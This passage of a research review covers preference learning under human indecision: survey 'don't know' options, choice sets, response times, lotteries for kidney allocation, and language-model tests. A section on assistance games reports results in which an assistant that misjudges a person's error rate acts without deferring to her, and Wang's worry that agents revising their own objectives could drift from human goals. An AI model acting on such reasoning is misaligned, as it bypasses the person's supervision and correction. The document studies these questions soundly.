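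*Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2023) estimates the number of utilities along with the utilities themselves, and its method outperformed earlier ones in simulations. Drago and colleagues instead assume that the developer knows the number of objectives. They note that finding the smallest number that fits a finite set of incomplete preferences is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

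Choice sets also have drawbacks. The set of unbeaten options depends only on how each utility ranks the options, so exact choice sets don't reveal how large the differences are or provide a summed utility to fall back on. The person also has to keep at least one option, so she can't reject a menu of only bad options. And someone who keeps every option to save effort gives the same answer as someone who finds them all incomparable.

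## Designing questions that people may decline to answer

How often people report indecision depends partly on how a survey lets them report it. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, asked 4,810 US adults whether they supported or opposed eight policies. Everyone could skip questions, but only half saw a "don't know" button. Those without the button skipped 10 of 19,240 questions, while those with it skipped or answered "don't know" 2,868 times, or 15 per cent of the time. A designer who offered only a way to skip could conclude that almost everyone had a preference.

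### What each answer invites

The table lists six answers that let people decline to choose. The pairings follow from the causes of indecision and are not experimental results.

| Answer | Suits people who | May also attract people who |
|---|---|---|
| "About equal" | see little difference between the options | are torn and find no better answer on the list |
| "I can't choose" | have strong reasons on both sides | see little difference, or don't want responsibility |
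| "I need more information" | lack a fact that would decide the matter | want to put off a hard choice |
| "Flip a coin" | think chance is the fair way to decide | are indifferent, torn or unwilling to decide |
| "Both are bad" | would reject either option | prefer one but want to object to both |
| Skip | don't want to answer at all | are in a hurry |

A "no preference" button would combine most of these rows. "Flip a coin" is unusual because it is a decision, whereas skipping the question leaves the outcome open. Someone who objects to playing god might accept either option, but someone who wants both patients to have an equal chance would accept only the coin flip.

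Someone who thinks two chatbot replies are both bad may still think one is worse than the other. If the survey makes them choose one answer from "first", "second" and "both are bad", they can report only one of these judgments. The survey can record both by asking which reply is better and then whether each is acceptable.

### How an exit changes the other answers

Letting people decline to choose can also affect the answers of those who do choose. Dhar and Simonson (2003) compared product choices with and without the option of buying nothing. When people could decline, options that were average in every respect made up a smaller share of the products chosen. The compromise effect, in which people favour the middle of three options, also weakened. This suggests that some people pick a safe middle option because they have to pick something.

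The study also found that letting people decline strengthened the attraction effect, in which people choose an option more often when a similar but worse one is also offered. In other experiments, that effect disappeared when people could decline, so the evidence is mixed.

*Coping with Ambivalence* (Nowlis, Kahn and Dhar, 2002) reports six studies in which removing the neutral answer from a rating scale changed how people judged options with both strong good features and strong bad ones. People are most likely to feel torn about such options.

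*Rejectable Choice Sets* argues that letting people decline to choose may change their choices even if nobody declines. One possible reason is that people who can decline consider whether each option is good enough, as well as which is better. If so, an analyst who deletes the undecided answers won't get the choices that the remaining people would have made if they had been unable to decline.

### Lost preferences and invented ones

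Survey researchers disagree about whether offering a "no opinion" option does more good than harm. *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick et al., 2002) made the influential case against it, using nine experiments in three household surveys. The option attracted the least educated respondents most, and also people who answered in secret. Krosnick and colleagues argued that many people who chose it had opinions but wanted to avoid the effort of working them out, which survey researchers call satisficing. On this view, the option shrinks the dataset without improving the remaining answers. Many surveys now omit it for that reason.

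But people with less education may also be more likely to have no opinion. In Elkjær and Wlezien's experiment, the "don't know" button raised non-answers by more than 20 percentage points among people who answered at most one of five factual questions about politics correctly, and by only about 10 points among those who answered four or five correctly. Both explanations predict this difference. The share of non-answers also varied by topic, from about 6 per cent on the most familiar policies to 38.5 per cent on the estate tax.

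The explanations predict different balances of opinion. If people decline only to save effort, those who still answer should split about the same way as everyone would if forced to choose. If forced choice makes people guess, it should move the result closer to an even split.

Without the button, an average of 67.3 per cent of people supported a policy. With it, 58.8 per cent did, which is just under 70 per cent of those who gave a view. If the button didn't change anyone else's answer, the people who used it would have supported the policies roughly 60 per cent of the time when forced to choose. As in the first kidney survey, the undecided people seem to have leaned the same way as everyone else, but less strongly, which would fit a mixture of real preferences and guesses. But the overall shift in opinion was only about 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

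The least informed respondents showed larger shifts. Without the button, they split almost evenly on whether to keep the estate tax. With it, only 39 per cent of those who gave a view wanted to keep it, a drop of 10 points. Elkjær and Wlezien attribute such differences to guessing, but guessing probably can't explain the whole drop. If half of the group had no view and guessed, support for keeping the tax would be about 45 per cent without the button, and it would reach 50 per cent only if everyone guessed. Either the people without a view leaned towards keeping the tax, or part of the drop is due to chance, which is plausible because the margin of error puts the drop anywhere from about 2 to 18 points.

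The button also raised the least informed group's support by 5.6 points for an infrastructure bill and 7.2 points for the court ruling that had legalised abortion. On both issues, it reversed whether the least or best informed group appeared more supportive. But three of the eight policies showed no such effect, and with 24 combinations of policy and knowledge group, chance alone would likely produce about one significant result.

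Each format has a drawback for a system that learns from such answers. Forced choice can make a group look divided when the members who hold a view mostly agree. Offering an exit removes about twice as many answers from the least informed people as from the best informed, so the least informed people's views count for less unless the analyst corrects for it. Losing data is probably the larger problem on familiar questions, because most people have a view to report, while invented preferences are the greater risk on unfamiliar ones.

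A survey can combine the formats by requiring a random half of participants to choose, as in the kidney survey, so that the analyst can estimate how the undecided people lean as a group. Another design asks undecided people which way they lean. Elkjær and Wlezien tried something similar by repeating three questions with the formats swapped. One respondent, who had first answered "don't know" about the estate tax, wrote to complain that they hadn't learned the answer "in the space of a few pages" and that their forced answer should not count. A follow-up question should therefore accept "neither way", and the analyst should keep the leanings separate from the original choices.

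Practice questions, like the trade-off exercises in Dhar's study, may also reduce how often people decline to answer because they are unfamiliar with the task, without forcing anyone to choose.

### Can people say why they are undecided?

Offering separate answers for separate causes of indecision is useful only if people can tell the causes apart, and Wang doubts that they can. A survey could offer "incommensurable", Wang's term for incomparable, as well as "equal". But few people know the concept, and Wang argues that distinguishing it from uncertainty or indifference takes rigorous conceptual work. Teaching it to everyone is hardly feasible, and a small group of trained experts would not represent the rest of the population.

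In Flanigan and Si's simulations, one generic undecided answer worked almost as well as two separate ones, which resolves part of this objection. The program could usually infer the cause of indecision from the options. Suppose a person has two priorities and both thresholds are 0.25. If the gaps on the two priorities are +0.8 and −0.7, there is strong evidence on both sides whatever the weights are, so an undecided answer must mean conflict.

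For some pairs, an undecided answer is ambiguous. If the gaps on the two priorities are +0.8 and −0.2, it could mean indifference, which puts the first priority's weight below 0.08, or conflict, which puts it between 0.13 and 0.29. Offering separate answers for indifference and conflict would settle this immediately, but another well-chosen question could also settle it.

However, the simulated people were undecided for only these two reasons, so the result doesn't address Wang's worry about uncertainty. The objection is also more serious for Drago and colleagues' model, which relies on the difference between "indifferent" and "incomparable" to discover people's objectives.

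Designers can also test for the causes without asking people to name them. The small-improvement test takes extra questions, but respondents don't have to call the options "incomparable". To check for missing information, designers can supply the fact a respondent asked for and repeat the question. If she still can't choose, that fact was not the only obstacle.

Plain-language reasons, like those that Dickerson and colleagues offered to language models, may work better than Wang expects, but they need testing on people. Researchers could ask people the same questions twice and see whether they give the same reasons. They could also check whether people who answered "about equal" choose the improved option in a small-improvement test, and whether those who answered "I can't choose" remain undecided.

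### Response time and stated confidence

Indirect measures can reveal hesitation even when people have to choose. Response time is the cheapest, because software can record it without asking anything extra. Researchers often interpret it with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary for A or for B. If the evidence drifts towards A at a rate equal to the utility gap $g$, and each boundary is a distance $a$ from the starting point, then

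$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2ag}}\qquad \text{average time}=\frac{a}{g}\tanh(ag)$$

The choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, except for the scale of the gap. The table gives the predictions for $a=1$, with times relative to the time for a choice between two equal options.

| Utility gap | Chooses A | Average time |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

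When the gap rises from 2 to 3, the choices barely change, but the average time falls by almost a third. Response times are therefore most useful for measuring strong preferences. Li and colleagues used this relationship in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) to learn preferences faster in simulations based on three datasets of human choices. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) extended the idea to reward models. They proved that for linear rewards, the error from choices alone can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards, but that with response times it grows only polynomially.

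The model is less useful for finding out why someone hesitated. It predicts the same delay when two options are nearly identical as when the reasons for each are strong and evenly matched. But people may settle a trivial choice quickly because they don't care about the result, and agonise over a serious one. A slow answer may also come from a long text or an interruption. An analyst would at least have to compare each person's response times with their usual speed and allow for the length of the options.

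Stated confidence is more direct. After each answer, Elkjær and Wlezien asked people how sure they were, on a four-point scale from "not sure at all" to "extremely sure". People who could answer "don't know" were more confident in the views they gave. The largest difference was on the estate tax, where confidence averaged 3.39 with that option and 3.0 without it. If the option didn't affect the confidence of people who would have answered anyway, those who chose "don't know" would have averaged about 2.4 under forced choice, between "not very sure" and "fairly sure".

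Identifying these people by their low confidence would still miss many of them. Only about a fifth of those who gave a view on the estate tax were unsure of it, but 38.5 per cent of respondents answered "don't know" when that option was offered. Some of the people who would have chosen "don't know" must therefore have said they were at least fairly sure. Perhaps people feel more certain once they have committed themselves, or don't like to admit that they guessed.

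Confidence also differs from conflict, since someone can be sure of a decision and still feel torn about it. A survey could therefore ask about conflict after each choice. Flanigan and Si cite experiments by Rosas and colleagues (2019) in which many people reported conflict while judging moral dilemmas. Adding this question records the conflict and keeps the choice, but it lengthens the survey and doesn't help people who object to choosing at all.

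### Choosing which questions to ask

A program that lets people decline to choose should account for that option when it selects questions. Bıyık and colleagues (2019) did this in *Asking Easy Questions* for robots that learn what people want by showing them pairs of movements. An earlier method favoured questions whose answers the program couldn't predict. It can end up showing two identical movements, because the person's choice between them is random whatever they value.

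Bıyık and colleagues instead chose the question with the highest expected information gain:

$$\text{information gain}=H(\text{answer})-\mathbb{E}_w\big[H(\text{answer}\mid w)\big]$$

Here $H$ measures how unpredictable an answer is, and $w$ is the set of weights that describe what the person values. The first term is high when the program can't predict the answer, and the second is high when even someone who knew the weights couldn't predict it. A good question therefore has an answer that is hard for the program to predict but easy for the person to give. If the question compares two identical movements, the terms are equal and the gain is zero.

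The same method can include "about equal" as an answer, which Bıyık and colleagues modelled with Rao and Kupper's threshold. This can make a question more informative. Suppose a person is equally likely to be one of two types. When asked to choose between A and B, the first type is undecided 80 per cent of the time and picks each option 10 per cent of the time. The second type picks A 80 per cent of the time, picks B 10 per cent and is undecided 10 per cent. If people can report indecision, the question yields about 0.45 bits of information about their type on average. If they have to choose, and pick at random when undecided, it yields only about 0.10 bits.

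Wilde and colleagues (2021) later replaced the fixed answers with a slider on which people mark how strongly they prefer one movement over the other. It records more detail, but its midpoint has the same ambiguity as a tie.

Flanigan and Si's programs also chose questions by information gain. For most threshold settings, the programs that learned from undecided answers asked some questions likely to produce decided answers and some likely to produce undecided ones. Designers who remove every question that people find hard would therefore lose some of the most informative ones.

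Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, reach a related conclusion from decisions in which the facts are uncertain. In their example, an emergency doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let $q$ be the chance that the patient is having one, $c$ the cost of treating someone who isn't, and $1-c$ the cost of failing to treat someone who is. The doctor should treat the patient if the expected cost of not treating is at least as high as the expected cost of treating:

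$$q(1-c)\ge(1-q)c\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q\ge c$$

A doctor who treats everyone with at least a 10 per cent chance of a heart attack has a $c$ of 0.1, and so considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as a needless treatment. If every diagnosis were certain, all doctors would make the same decisions whatever their $c$, so nobody could learn $c$ from their choices.

Laidlaw and Russell prove that the number of decisions an observer needs is proportional to $1/(p\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the desired precision and $p$ is the density of cases near the threshold. If patients' chances were spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, about 370 decisions would be enough to find $c$ to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence. If only a tenth as many cases fell near the threshold, the observer would need about ten times as many decisions. Under certain conditions, the method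 also works for people who make systematic mistakes, such as a doctor who ignores one of the test results.

An analyst who could choose the cases could halve the possible range with each question and would need only six questions. But people may judge a described case differently from a real one, which is one reason Laidlaw and Russell study observed decisions.

This result is consistent with the advice to ask easy questions. The observer can't predict the doctor's decision, and the doctor is uncertain about the diagnosis, but in the basic model the doctor always knows how likely a diagnosis must be to justify treatment.

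Real doctors may not have an exact threshold. Suppose one always treats patients whose chance of a heart attack is above 14 per cent, never treats those below 8 per cent, and can't decide in between. If forced to choose, this doctor might give erratic answers in that range, and a method that assumed a single threshold would settle on one value, such as 11 per cent. If the doctor could answer "I can't decide", the method could find both ends of the range with a few more questions. Those limits imply that the doctor considers a missed heart attack between about 6 and 11.5 times as bad as a needless treatment.

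## What an AI system should do where people are undecided

A system that has learned where people are undecided still has to act, and this is difficult. In a case from McElfresh and colleagues, for example, two kidney patients differ by one drink a week. Most people would rather flip a coin between them, but people who are forced to choose overwhelmingly favour the lighter drinker.

### How a slight lean becomes a fixed rule

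Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and nine in ten people pick the lighter drinker when they have to choose. A program that always picks the patient with the higher score would give no kidneys to the heavier drinkers across 1,000 such pairs. They would get about 100 if the program picked each patient as often as people did when forced to choose, and about 500 if it flipped a coin.

The lean also affects other comparisons. If nine in ten people favour a patient who has three drinks a week over one who has four, the implied utility gap is 2.2. Suppose that 82 per cent also favour a patient with a dependent child over one without, which implies a gap of 1.5. If the scores add up, a childless patient who has three drinks a week outranks a parent who has four. Perhaps nobody in the survey thinks that one weekly drink matters more than a child, but the model infers this from the size of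 the majorities.

Chatbot training can exaggerate a lean too. The usual objective, which rewards high-scoring replies but penalises drift from the starting model, has a known best solution:

$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\;e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either of two replies, and 60 per cent of people prefer the first, a reward gap of 0.41. The trained model gives the first reply 60 per cent of the time with a penalty weight $\beta$ of 1, and 98 per cent of the time with a $\beta$ of 0.1. Real training only approximates this solution, but a weak penalty still pushes the model towards the more popular reply.

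### Guessing, drawing lots, asking and shortlisting

Picking the higher-scoring option makes sense when the options are nearly equal and the decision is a one-off. Someone who would be happy with either reply loses nothing, and nobody has to answer another question. A fixed rule is also predictable, so a patient who loses out can find out why. But when the same decision keeps coming up, following a slight preference or a small error in the scores hurts the same people each time. And if the options are incomparable, a higher score doesn't mean that anyone prefers that option.

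A lottery avoids a fixed rule against heavier drinkers. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues similarly that a chatbot that always gives the same answer to a controversial question will always leave out some considerations on one side.

People who ask for a coin flip only to avoid responsibility might accept any procedure that makes the decision for them, even one that isn't random, such as using the program's best guess.

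Lotteries have drawbacks as well. Tossing a coin seems the wrong way for Sartre's student to choose between his mother and the Free French. Wang adds that randomising breaks the causal link between an agent's internal states and its choice, which partly releases the agent from accountability. It is also hard to decide when to use a lottery. Suppose a program flips a coin if two patients differ by one drink a week and favours the lighter drinker if they differ by more. Among patients who have three, four and five drinks a week, the heaviest drinker is ruled out by the lightest, and the patients who have three and four get an even chance. If the lightest drinker then finds another donor, the heaviest drinker's chance jumps from zero to 50 per cent. A lottery whose odds shift gradually with the utility gap would avoid such jumps, but people who want an even chance for both patients wouldn't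 get it.

Asking the person is the best policy if they are missing a fact or can still think the matter through. Wang reports that Chang, who proposed the idea of parity, favours keeping a human in the loop for hard choices. But asking again can just force a choice after a delay, so a system that asks should accept "flip a coin" or "you decide" as an answer.

Sometimes the system doesn't have to choose. A chatbot can show two replies and let the user pick. Conitzer and colleagues describe voting rules that select a small set of answers to represent what different people want, which a chatbot could then combine into a list. Offering several options won't work when allocating a kidney, because only one patient can receive it.

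Shortlists can also get long if the system removes only options that another option beats on every criterion. With ten random options, an average of about three remain if there are two independent criteria, and about eight if there are five.

A system that picks freely from a shortlist also has to keep track of the options it has given up. In the career example, an agent managing the person's job offers might swap the better-paid legal job for the philosophy job, and later swap that for the legal job at its original, lower salary. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she ends up with the same job she started with for less pay. The agent can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one it has already given up.

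### Decisions that cannot wait

A driverless car has to choose a path many times a second. Its software typically does this by minimising a weighted sum of terms for safety, comfort, progress and energy use. Wang points out that handing every hard choice to the driver would defeat the purpose of the car and could be dangerous. Financial trading, healthcare and military systems probably face similar limits.

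People can still make the hard choice in advance by choosing a rule. Wang describes a study by Bertsimas and colleagues (2020) of how far a donated liver should travel to reach a patient. Sharing livers more widely gives the sickest patients access wherever they live, but longer transport puts the organ at more risk. The study simulated hundreds of policies and measured deaths, differences in access between regions, and transport distances. The researchers could then rule out policies that did worse than another on every measure, and they left the choice among the rest to policymakers. Once policymakers choose, the rule can rank patients as soon as a liver becomes available.

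People who set a rule in advance still have to decide how many deaths to accept for greater fairness between regions, but they have time to think and can see how the rule affects the whole population. Setting a rule also suits people who care about the overall pattern of decisions, since questions about single patients can miss such priorities. The rule could include a lottery for close cases, so a quick decision doesn't have to be a best guess. If there is no rule, a cautious default is the option that is easiest to reverse.

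### Decisions for groups

In a group decision, "flip a coin" can count as a missing vote or as a vote for a lottery. On one question in the first kidney survey, 35 of 62 people asked for a coin flip, although 54 of the 60 people who had to choose picked the same patient. The lottery wins a majority if coin flips count as votes for it, but the favoured patient wins by 22 votes to 5 if they count as missing votes.

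A compromise is to pick one respondent at random and do what that person asked. The favoured patient would then get the kidney 64 per cent of the time, the same figure as counting each coin-flip answer as half a vote for each patient. Splitting undecided answers this way can distort the scores a model learns, but it gives the right odds for this lottery.

Agreement between people may not remove indecision. Wang imagines ethics experts who all agree on which values matter and that several ways of weighting them are acceptable. They have no dispute for a vote to settle, but they still can't rank some options. Conitzer and colleagues consider building separate systems for groups that disagree, but that wouldn't help people who are each undecided.

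### Forced choices and the reason to defer

Forcing people to choose can also make an AI assistant less likely to consult them. Benavoli and colleagues study this with the assistance game, a model in which an assistant tries to serve a person's preferences but has to learn them from her choices. In their example, a customer service worker is deciding whether to refund a customer for a defective product. Suppose she plans to give the refund at once, but the assistant's proposal is to have the product sent back for inspection first. The assistant can carry out its proposal, leave her plan in place, or defer by letting her accept the proposal or switch the assistant off.

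A simplified version shows when deferring pays. Let $p$ be the assistant's estimate of the chance that its proposal is better, by 2 units of her utility. Otherwise it is worse by 2. Let $e$ be the chance that she makes the wrong decision when asked. The expected gains over her original plan are

$$\text{acting at once: } 4p-2\qquad\text{deferring: } 2(p-e)$$

When $p$ is above one half, deferring is better than acting if her chance of being wrong, $e$, is less than the assistant's, $1-p$. A perfectly rational person is never wrong about her own preferences, so the assistant never does better by acting without her. If she sometimes makes mistakes and the assistant is certain that it is right, it has no reason to defer. Benavoli and colleagues prove corresponding results for a more general model. An assistant stays under the supervision of a person who is not perfectly rational only if it accounts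 for its own uncertainty about what she wants.

This matters for incomparable options because forced choices between them make a person look less than fully rational. Suppose the person in the career example picks at random whenever philosophy is one of the two options. The best Bradley-Terry fit then lowers her predicted chance of choosing the better-paid legal career over the original one from 95 to 79 per cent. An assistant relying on this fit would estimate her error rate on that choice at 21 per cent instead of the true 5 per cent.

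If the assistant is 85 per cent sure of its proposal, acting at once is worth 1.4. Deferring would be worth 1.6 at her true error rate, but only 1.28 at the inferred one, so the assistant acts without asking her, even though she finds this decision easy. The inferred rate is higher than the true one because she answered questions about philosophy at random.

If a person can answer that both options are acceptable, and the assistant learns several utilities instead of one, it no longer has to treat those answers as mistakes. These are mathematical results about idealised assistants, and a chatbot may have other reasons to ask for permission, such as an instruction from its developer. They also don't give the assistant a reason to ask again about two options the person has already said she can't rank. The reason to ask again has to be that she might decide after thinking about it, or that the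 decision should be hers anyway.

### Agents that do not recognise hard choices

Wang argues that AI agents can't identify hard choices, meaning choices between incomparable options, and couldn't resolve them even if they did.

The identification problem, an agent's inability to recognise a hard choice, comes from how designers build agents to pursue several objectives. Many agents maximise a weighted sum, which always produces a winner or an exact tie. Others find the Pareto optimal options, but these can include options that are easy to choose between. Neither preventing the Holocaust nor having a piece of cake is better on every objective, yet nobody finds that choice hard. Measuring how evenly an agent's probabilities are spread doesn't work either, since an even spread can come from equality, ignorance or conflict.

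Wang gives three reasons why this matters. Often no single set of weights is correct, so a system that needs exact weights can't represent people's values. Data on people's choices don't show which choices were arbitrary. And people may distrust an agent that never finds a choice hard, just as they would distrust Sartre's student if he had chosen without a struggle.

The argument about trust is the weakest of these, because people have long relied on ordinary software that never signals indecision. Wang accepts this but says that AI agents do more general work with less supervision, which makes the old problem more serious.

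Wang also suggests a way to identify hard choices. An agent could contain several reward models with slightly different weights and prefer an option only when every model ranks it first. Suppose one model gives low prices 45 per cent of the weight and architecture 55 per cent, and another reverses the weights. Lisbon scores 10 for low prices and 0 for architecture, and Barcelona scores the opposite. The two models rank the cities differently, and they still do if Lisbon's score for low prices rises to 11, so the agent passes the small-improvement test. Both models rank Lisbon first only when that score rises above about 12.2.

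Wang's proposal is close to the multi-utility theory of incomplete preferences. Since such models already exist, the identification problem is an objection to one common design, not to AI in general. Wang doesn't test the proposal. The reward models might disagree because they had too little training data, or about two options that differ in trivial ways. An agent that asked for help each time would soon become annoying.

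The range of weights should therefore come from people's undecided answers. For the doctor who can't decide about patients with an 8 to 14 per cent chance of a heart attack, one model could use the 8 per cent limit and another the 14 per cent limit. The agent would also need some measure of the stakes to decide which disagreements between the models are worth raising.

For Wang, resolving a hard choice means coming to prefer one option through deliberation rather than just picking one. People can do this by rethinking their priorities. Sartre's student, for example, would have become a somewhat different person by deciding to fight. Wang argues that no known technology lets an AI agent revise its objectives in a comparable way, because even systems that adjust their own rewards do so within limits that people have designed.

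It isn't clear that agents should have this ability. Wang notes that an agent that revised its objectives might drift from human goals and become harder to interpret, and that some value trade-offs may belong to people alone. But there may be cases where an agent can't wait for a person and a random pick would be inappropriate. If society ever holds AI agents accountable for such choices, they would also need to be able to resolve them, though Wang calls this "a big 'if'".

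Resolving a person's indecision seems to be the wrong goal for an assistant that acts on their behalf. Suppose a student can't decide between going to war and staying with his mother. If the assistant changed its own priorities until it preferred the war, that would be no evidence of what the student would have come to prefer. The assistant could help him more by giving him facts or showing him what each choice would commit him to.

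### How language models behave

Wang treats language models as a separate case, because a chatbot that recommends Lisbon is arguably predicting text, not weighing its own objectives. But people act on chatbots' recommendations, so it matters whether their answers reflect that a choice is open. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), an early test of 28 models, found that most were uncertain in ambiguous moral scenarios, but most of those from OpenAI and Anthropic gave confident answers.

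In the kidney study by Dickerson and colleagues, models from 2024 and 2025 rarely gave an undecided answer under any wording, and their answers varied little when they had to choose a patient. Each model answered the same 14 questions 60 times. On average, people went against the majority 17 per cent of the time, while the models departed from their own usual answers between 0.2 and 6 per cent of the time. Some difference is expected, because one model's repeated answers should vary less than the answers of many different people. But a hospital that consulted a single model would get the same recommendation for the same case nearly every time.

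Two of the questions resemble the one-drink case, with patients who differ only by one drink a day. At the default settings, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash picked the lighter drinker at least 98 per cent of the time on both.

The test format also affected the models' choices. The models normally answered the questions in one long conversation. When Dickerson and colleagues asked each question in a fresh conversation, Gemini 1.5 Pro always chose the coin flip on two questions where the patients differed only in drinking, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B always did so on one. Some models can therefore choose a lottery in the kind of case where people want one, but earlier answers in the conversation may keep them from doing so.

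In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested whether models notice when a person's stated preferences leave a question open. They gave four models a list of 150 comparisons among 100 items and asked which of two items the person preferred. Sometimes the answer followed from a long chain of comparisons, and sometimes the list did not determine an answer. The table shows the share of correct answers, based on 30 attempts at each kind of question. In the columns marked "option", the models could choose "there is not enough information to decide".

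| Model | No answer follows | No answer follows, option | An answer follows | An answer follows, option |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 100% | 17% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 23% | 10% |

GPT-5.2 often stopped searching before it found the chain, so it also reported no answer when there was one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite problem until the extra option made it abstain too often. The first two columns alone would make GPT-5.2 look well calibrated, because a test that includes only open questions can reward a model for always abstaining.

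All four models did badly at comparing bundles. Suppose a person ranks sushi first, then burgers, jambalaya and tiramisu. This ranking doesn't show whether she would prefer sushi and tiramisu or burgers and jambalaya. Every model chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item in at least 80 per cent of such cases, usually without mentioning that this was an assumption. The models did the same when they compared one item with as many as 20 lower-ranked ones. In a follow-up that described the ranking as a person's taste in food, GPT-5.2 failed to identify the question as open in all 60 attempts. An assistant that did this would treat a person's top priority as always decisive.

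These questions test gaps in what a person has said, not conflicts between her values. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

In *Dropouts in Confidence*, Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026) tried to make models less certain. They gave trolley problems to 32 open-source models and used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, while the models answered. This made the models' answers match human preferences significantly better.

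Total uncertainty is made up of the average uncertainty of each thinned-out version of the model and the disagreement between versions. If one version gives a 95 per cent probability that someone should pull the lever and another gives a 95 per cent probability that they shouldn't, the average is an even split, although each version has little uncertainty. Kwon and colleagues found that dropout mainly increased the disagreement. The versions resemble Wang's set of reward models, except that they disagree because of random disruption and not because they use different acceptable weightings.

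The better match with people doesn't necessarily mean that the models got better at recognising hard cases. If 60 per cent of people would pull the lever and a model gives that answer a probability of 95 per cent, almost anything that makes the model less certain will bring it closer to the human figure. The fine-tuned models in the kidney study had a similar weakness, since most of their coin-flip answers were on the wrong questions.

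### Who decides what to correct

A developer who thinks that indecision hides people's real preferences may want to correct for it. Conitzer and colleagues ask, but do not answer, whether such "true" values correspond to anything real, whether a correction might remove valuable information, and whether developers could abuse it to get rid of inconvenient feedback.

The kidney question with 35 coin flips shows how easy such abuse would be. A developer who dismissed the coin flips as avoidance could report that 81 per cent of people support giving the kidney to the favoured patient, although only 22 of 62 chose that. A developer who wanted a lottery could dismiss the forced answers as guesses, although 54 of 60 people gave the same answer, which is very unlikely if they were guessing. Even well-meant corrections can change results, as removing inconsistent annotators did for the PluriHarms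 ratings.

Leaving the data uncorrected also involves an assumption, because a standard Bradley-Terry model treats inconsistent answers as noise around a fixed preference. Developers can make corrections harder to abuse by keeping the original answers, deciding how to treat undecided ones before seeing the results, and publishing what the system would do under each treatment. They can also check a correction with the people whose answers it changes. In the one-drink case, they would show respondents the learned rule, which always gives the kidney to the lighter drinker, and ask whether they accept it.
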